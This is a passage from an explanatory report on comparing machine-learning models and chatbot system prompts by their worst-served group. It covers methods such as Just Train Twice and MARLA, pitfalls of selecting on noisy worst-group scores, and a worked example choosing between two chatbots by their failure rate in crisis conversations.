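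The earlier bound for undetected crises also applies to crises that no profile represents. Even if the model's risk were at most 1% for every profile, the profiles would have to represent about 96% of real crises before we could certify the model at the 5% limit. Adding profiles helps only if they resemble people whom the existing ones miss, so a thousand variations on a user who openly states a plan would barely change the bound.

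Nobody knows what share of real crises any of these tests represents, but an evaluator can look for gaps. For example, they can check whether each person behind the 19 volunteered logs, all from people who reported psychological harm, resembles a profile in the test. They can then add a profile for anyone without a match. Even if all 19 had a match, the test could still miss up to 15% of such people, and that figure assumes the volunteers were a random sample of harmed users, which they were not.

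## Comparing models by their worst group

People evaluate models to choose between them, such as when deciding which model to release, which system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) to use, or which repair to keep. Many methods are described as producing or picking a candidate that works well for its worst-served group without group labels. Most do need labels, but at a later stage than one might expect.

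### Training twice

A well-known example comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. A briefly trained model tends to learn whatever works for most examples, so the examples it gets wrong often come from neglected groups. The method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data, and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times.

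On the bird photographs described earlier, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the list. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which needs a group label for every training photograph, reached 91.4%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the worst group was blond men, the three accuracies were 47.2%, 81.1% and 88.9%, in the same order.

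### Where the labels come back

The method requires choosing the number of passes in the first stage and the number of repeats in the second. If the first model trains for too long, it learns the exceptions too, and the list becomes less informative. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (a separate sample used for tuning) in which every example had a group label. They then used average accuracy instead to tune their own method and two others that don't use group labels in training.

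| Worst-group accuracy | Birds, tuned for average | Birds, tuned for worst group | Faces, tuned for average | Faces, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three did worse than an ordinary model tuned with group labels when they were tuned for average performance. Their success therefore depended on the group labels in the validation set.

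The validation set can be fairly small. Just Train Twice still worked with 119 labelled bird photographs or 993 labelled faces. But blond men were 0.9% of the training faces, so a random sample of 993 would contain about nine of them. A random sample of 993 chatbot conversations would contain one or two that involve a crisis.

Newer methods have the same requirement. *ProME* (2026) needs no group labels for its main training stage, but uses a group-labelled validation set to track candidates, fit the final layer, tune the settings and select the best candidate.

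*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a few group labels instead. It trains a group classifier on them, uses it to guess the missing labels, and then applies group distributionally robust optimisation. This beat methods without group labels even when only 1 to 33% of the training examples were labelled. However, the error allowed by its guarantee shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled examples from the rarest group. If someone labelled 10,000 random conversations, about 15 would count towards the guarantee for people in crisis.

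### Tuning without any group labels

If nobody can label the validation set either, the evaluator needs another way to choose between versions of a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always stops at the best worst-group accuracy.

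| Stop at the best | Worst-group accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy (the mean over classes) | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

A class is a possible right answer, such as "blond". Worst-class accuracy is a good substitute for worst-group accuracy when the neglected group makes up a larger share of one class than of the whole dataset. Blond men are 0.9% of the face photographs but about 6% of those of blond people, so their errors affect the accuracy for that class nearly seven times as much as the overall accuracy.

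Conversations with a chatbot don't have classes in this sense. We could sort them by whether the user needed a crisis response, but that would require labelling the crises. We could also sort them by topic and choose the model with the best result on its worst topic, but this would help only if crises were concentrated in a few topics.

Even when models were selected by worst-class accuracy, the training methods gained less than their original papers suggested. Just Train Twice reached 71.2% on the worst group of birds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training, but on faces it reached 48.3%, compared with 57.6%. Training on CVaR averaged 57.8% over the 12 datasets, and ordinary training averaged 59.9%.

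Yang and colleagues also found that the methods helped mainly with misleading cues, such as the water behind waterbirds, and with rare classes. They did little for groups that were simply rare in the training data, and tended to make things worse for groups missing from it. People in crisis may well be closer to these last two cases.

Labels found by an automatic search are even less reliable for choosing between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this on the Follicles dataset. Validation scores were an unreliable guide to test scores even with true labels, and when the labels came from a search method called SpRAy, choosing a model by validation score was about as arbitrary as choosing at random.

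*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to improve worst-group accuracy without group labels sometimes succeeded and sometimes did harm. On records of patients with acute heart disease, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, both meant to help neglected groups, lowered it to 67.2% and 52.7% respectively.

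Their own method, MARLA, starts from an ordinary trained model and gives more weight to cases where that model assigned a low probability to the right answer. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these cases vary most, and adjusts the output only along them. It reached 94.2% on the heart patients and had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. The debiasing method of Jain and colleagues, described earlier, has also done well without group labels. In judging whether a face was old or young, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 76.0%, slightly above the 74.8% that group distributionally robust optimisation achieved with full labels.

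So training without any group labels can work, but all these results were measured on test sets with group labels. On the heart patients, a developer without labels would at least have noticed the worst failure, because Automatic Feature Reweighting's average accuracy also fell, to 58.5%. On the photographs of faces, the average was misleading, because Just Train Twice had a slightly higher average accuracy than MARLA (95.9% against 95.2%) but a much lower worst-group accuracy (48.3% against 82.8%).

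### When the list of groups is incomplete

An evaluator may have labels for some groups and not others. Gourabathina and colleagues studied group distributionally robust optimisation with one group left out. They proved that, for at least one choice of the omitted group, either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the worst of the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for those groups treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. The method gives omitted groups no protection, though this doesn't mean that every omitted group suffers.

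The same thing can happen when choosing a model. Suppose the evaluator of Models A and B can group conversations only by language. Model A fails in 0.15% of non-English conversations and Model B in 0.16%, and both do better in English. Comparing the models by their worst named group then favours Model A, even though it fails ten times as often as Model B in crises.

In experiments, an incomplete list was often better than none. One task was to recognise toxic online comments, grouped by the identities they mentioned. The researchers revealed one identity for training and tuning, then tested on all of them. Worst-group accuracy was 48.0% for ordinary training and 63 to 67% for group distributionally robust optimisation, depending on which identity they revealed. But on the heart patients, with only age revealed for tuning, training on CVaR reached 47.5%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training.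 A partial list therefore seems worth using, as long as nobody takes a good result on it as evidence about the groups it leaves out.

### When all the groups are known

Group labels don't guarantee an improvement either. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of medical records, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. The records gave every patient's age and sex, and nearly always their race or ethnicity. They compared ordinary training with training separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the model that did best on its worst group, and several kinds of distributionally robust training.

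With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training, either overall or for any group. For predicting deaths in the largest database, choosing models by their worst group slightly improved the ranking of patients by risk overall, but not within the worst group. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping these groups may require more data or less noisy data. The contrast with the bird photographs makes sense, because the model there had learned a misleading cue that better training could correct. If the records contain too little information about a group, changing the weights won't add any.

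System prompts are easier to change than models. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 prompts for medical questions and 55 for consumer finance on five language models. Each topic had 60 questions, each phrased in 24 ways that differed, for example, in language and in how much the user seemed to know. A language model judged the answers on three measures, giving each prompt 72 scores. The researchers chose prompts using 20 of the questions on each topic and tested them on the other 40.

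The prompt with the best worst score on the first 20 questions often lost its advantage on the other 40. Across the ten combinations of model and topic, its worst score was better than that of the prompt with the best average in three, equal in three, and worse in four.

A weighted mixture of prompts did better. The researchers chose weights that minimised the worst expected score while keeping the average within 0.5% of the best prompt's. The mixture could be used by drawing a prompt at random for each conversation. On the new questions, it beat the best-average prompt in all ten combinations, measured by the mean of the worst quarter of scores.

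However, choosing a prompt by its average achieved about nine-tenths of the mixture's improvement over using no prompt. In this test, a prompt that helped most users also helped those with the worst results, but Model A and Model B show that this isn't always so.

A repair can leave the model unchanged. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. When a single threshold determined which answers to include, an ordinary bird classifier's sets contained the right answer for 89% of all photographs but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. Photographs of these birds made up 2.5% of those used to set the threshold, so they had little influence on it.

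Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's figure to about 85% without retraining. Across training methods, this figure varied by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. The choice of threshold affected the worst group's figure far more than the choice of training method did.

Using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing which group each case belongs to, both when setting the thresholds and when applying them to new cases. For example, a company might want its chatbot to pass a conversation to a safer model at a lower risk score when the user is in crisis, but it could apply that lower threshold only if it already knew the user was in crisis.

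### What a worst-group gain measures

Suppose a developer tries many candidates and reports that the best one raised the worst group's score by two points. The developer has selected from noisy scores twice, first taking the lowest-scoring group for each candidate and then picking the best candidate. Marchenko and Somov examined how these selections distort the reported gain from changing a prompt.

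In one study on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst-group score by 1.9 percentage points over a starting prompt. To find out how much of this could be luck, the researchers resampled the test comments 4,000 times. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's original gain from its new gain, so that no prompt had a true advantage, and recorded the largest of the 36 differences. These largest differences averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's gain on the original test.

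The same problem would affect a choice between chatbots. Suppose ten versions all have a true crisis risk of exactly 5%, and clinicians grade 300 crisis conversations for each. The best version will appear to have a risk of about 3.2% on average. With 300 conversations, the earlier sample-size rules allow at most eight failures for a certificate that the risk is below 5%. Each version has a 3.4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

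1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 29%.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new crisis conversations.

Taking the lowest-scoring group adds further noise. In the three benchmarks that Marchenko and Somov used, the gain expected by chance was about three times as large for the worst-group score as for the whole-test score. On CivilComments, the group that scored lowest in the original test was still lowest in fewer than half of the resamples.

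The worst-group score can also understate a real improvement, as it did in the multilingual test described earlier. The prompt that raised the Amharic score by 6.1 points raised the worst-group score by only 2.4, while another raised them by 5.5 and 3.4 points respectively. The first prompt is better for helping Amharic speakers, but the second is better for raising the lowest score across all languages.

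The gains also did not carry over to other models. On Gemma 3 12B, the model used to select the prompts, four prompts had significantly improved the group that was initially worst. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly harmed the group they had helped on Gemma. A company that updates its model should therefore measure the effect of its system prompt again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

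Marchenko and Somov ask authors to report seven things alongside a worst-group gain:

- the change on the whole test, without groups
- the result when the same examples are divided into random groups
- the number of candidates and the gain that chance alone would give the best of them
- how often the same group remains the worst when the test is resampled
- the number of groups and the width of the resulting confidence intervals
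- the gain for the group that was worst at the start
- the gain on another model

All but the last can be calculated from existing results. For a chatbot, the gain for the initially worst group is particularly useful. If Model B reduced the risk for people in crisis from 20% to 2%, but its own worst group were people with another problem, at 6%, the worst-group risk would fall by only 14 points, although the risk for people in crisis had fallen by 18.

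### Choosing between Model A and Model B

Suppose a company assigns users at random to Model A or Model B until each model has handled a million conversations. The example classifier flags about 2,200 of each model's conversations. Clinicians read these in random order, without knowing which model replied, until they have confirmed 300 crises for each. This takes about 550 flagged conversations per model. If the results match the true rates, they look like this:

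| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million conversations | 1,299 | 1,328 |
| Average risk, with 95% interval | 0.130% (0.123–0.137%) | 0.133% (0.126–0.140%) |
| Failures in 300 confirmed crises | 60 | 6 |
| Crisis risk, with 95% interval | 20% (16–25%) | 2% (0.7–4.3%) |

The average failure rate gives no good reason to prefer either model. Model A's is lower by 29 failures per million, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 71 fewer failures for Model B to 129 more. A leaderboard would still rank Model A first, and anyone choosing by the average alone would release it.

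In the crisis conversations, Model A's risk is clearly higher than Model B's, by 18 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 23). Model B's whole interval is below the 5% limit used earlier, while Model A's is far above it. Model B was a little lucky to pass so clearly, because with a true risk of 2% it would have at most eight failures in 300 conversations only about 85% of the time.

Model B has 270 fewer crisis failures per million conversations but about 300 more ordinary failures. At the unfavourable end of both 95% intervals, it has only about 200 fewer crisis failures and about 390 more ordinary ones. It would still be the better choice if one crisis failure is at least twice as bad as an ordinary failure. If crises made up only 0.05% of conversations, a crisis failure would have to be about six times as bad, which still seems a low threshold.

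All 300 confirmed crises for each model are ones that the classifier detected. If it misses 20% of crises, Model B could still be worse over all crises, but only if its failure rate in the undetected ones were more than

(0.8 × 18) / 0.2 = 72

percentage points higher than Model A's. At the low end of the interval for the difference, 53 points would be enough. If the classifier really misses 40% of crises, the two figures fall to 27 and 20 points. A reversal that large is possible, but it would be surprising in a model that does so much better in the crises we can see. We can therefore choose Model B with some confidence, even though we can't yet certify that its risk over all crises is below 5%.
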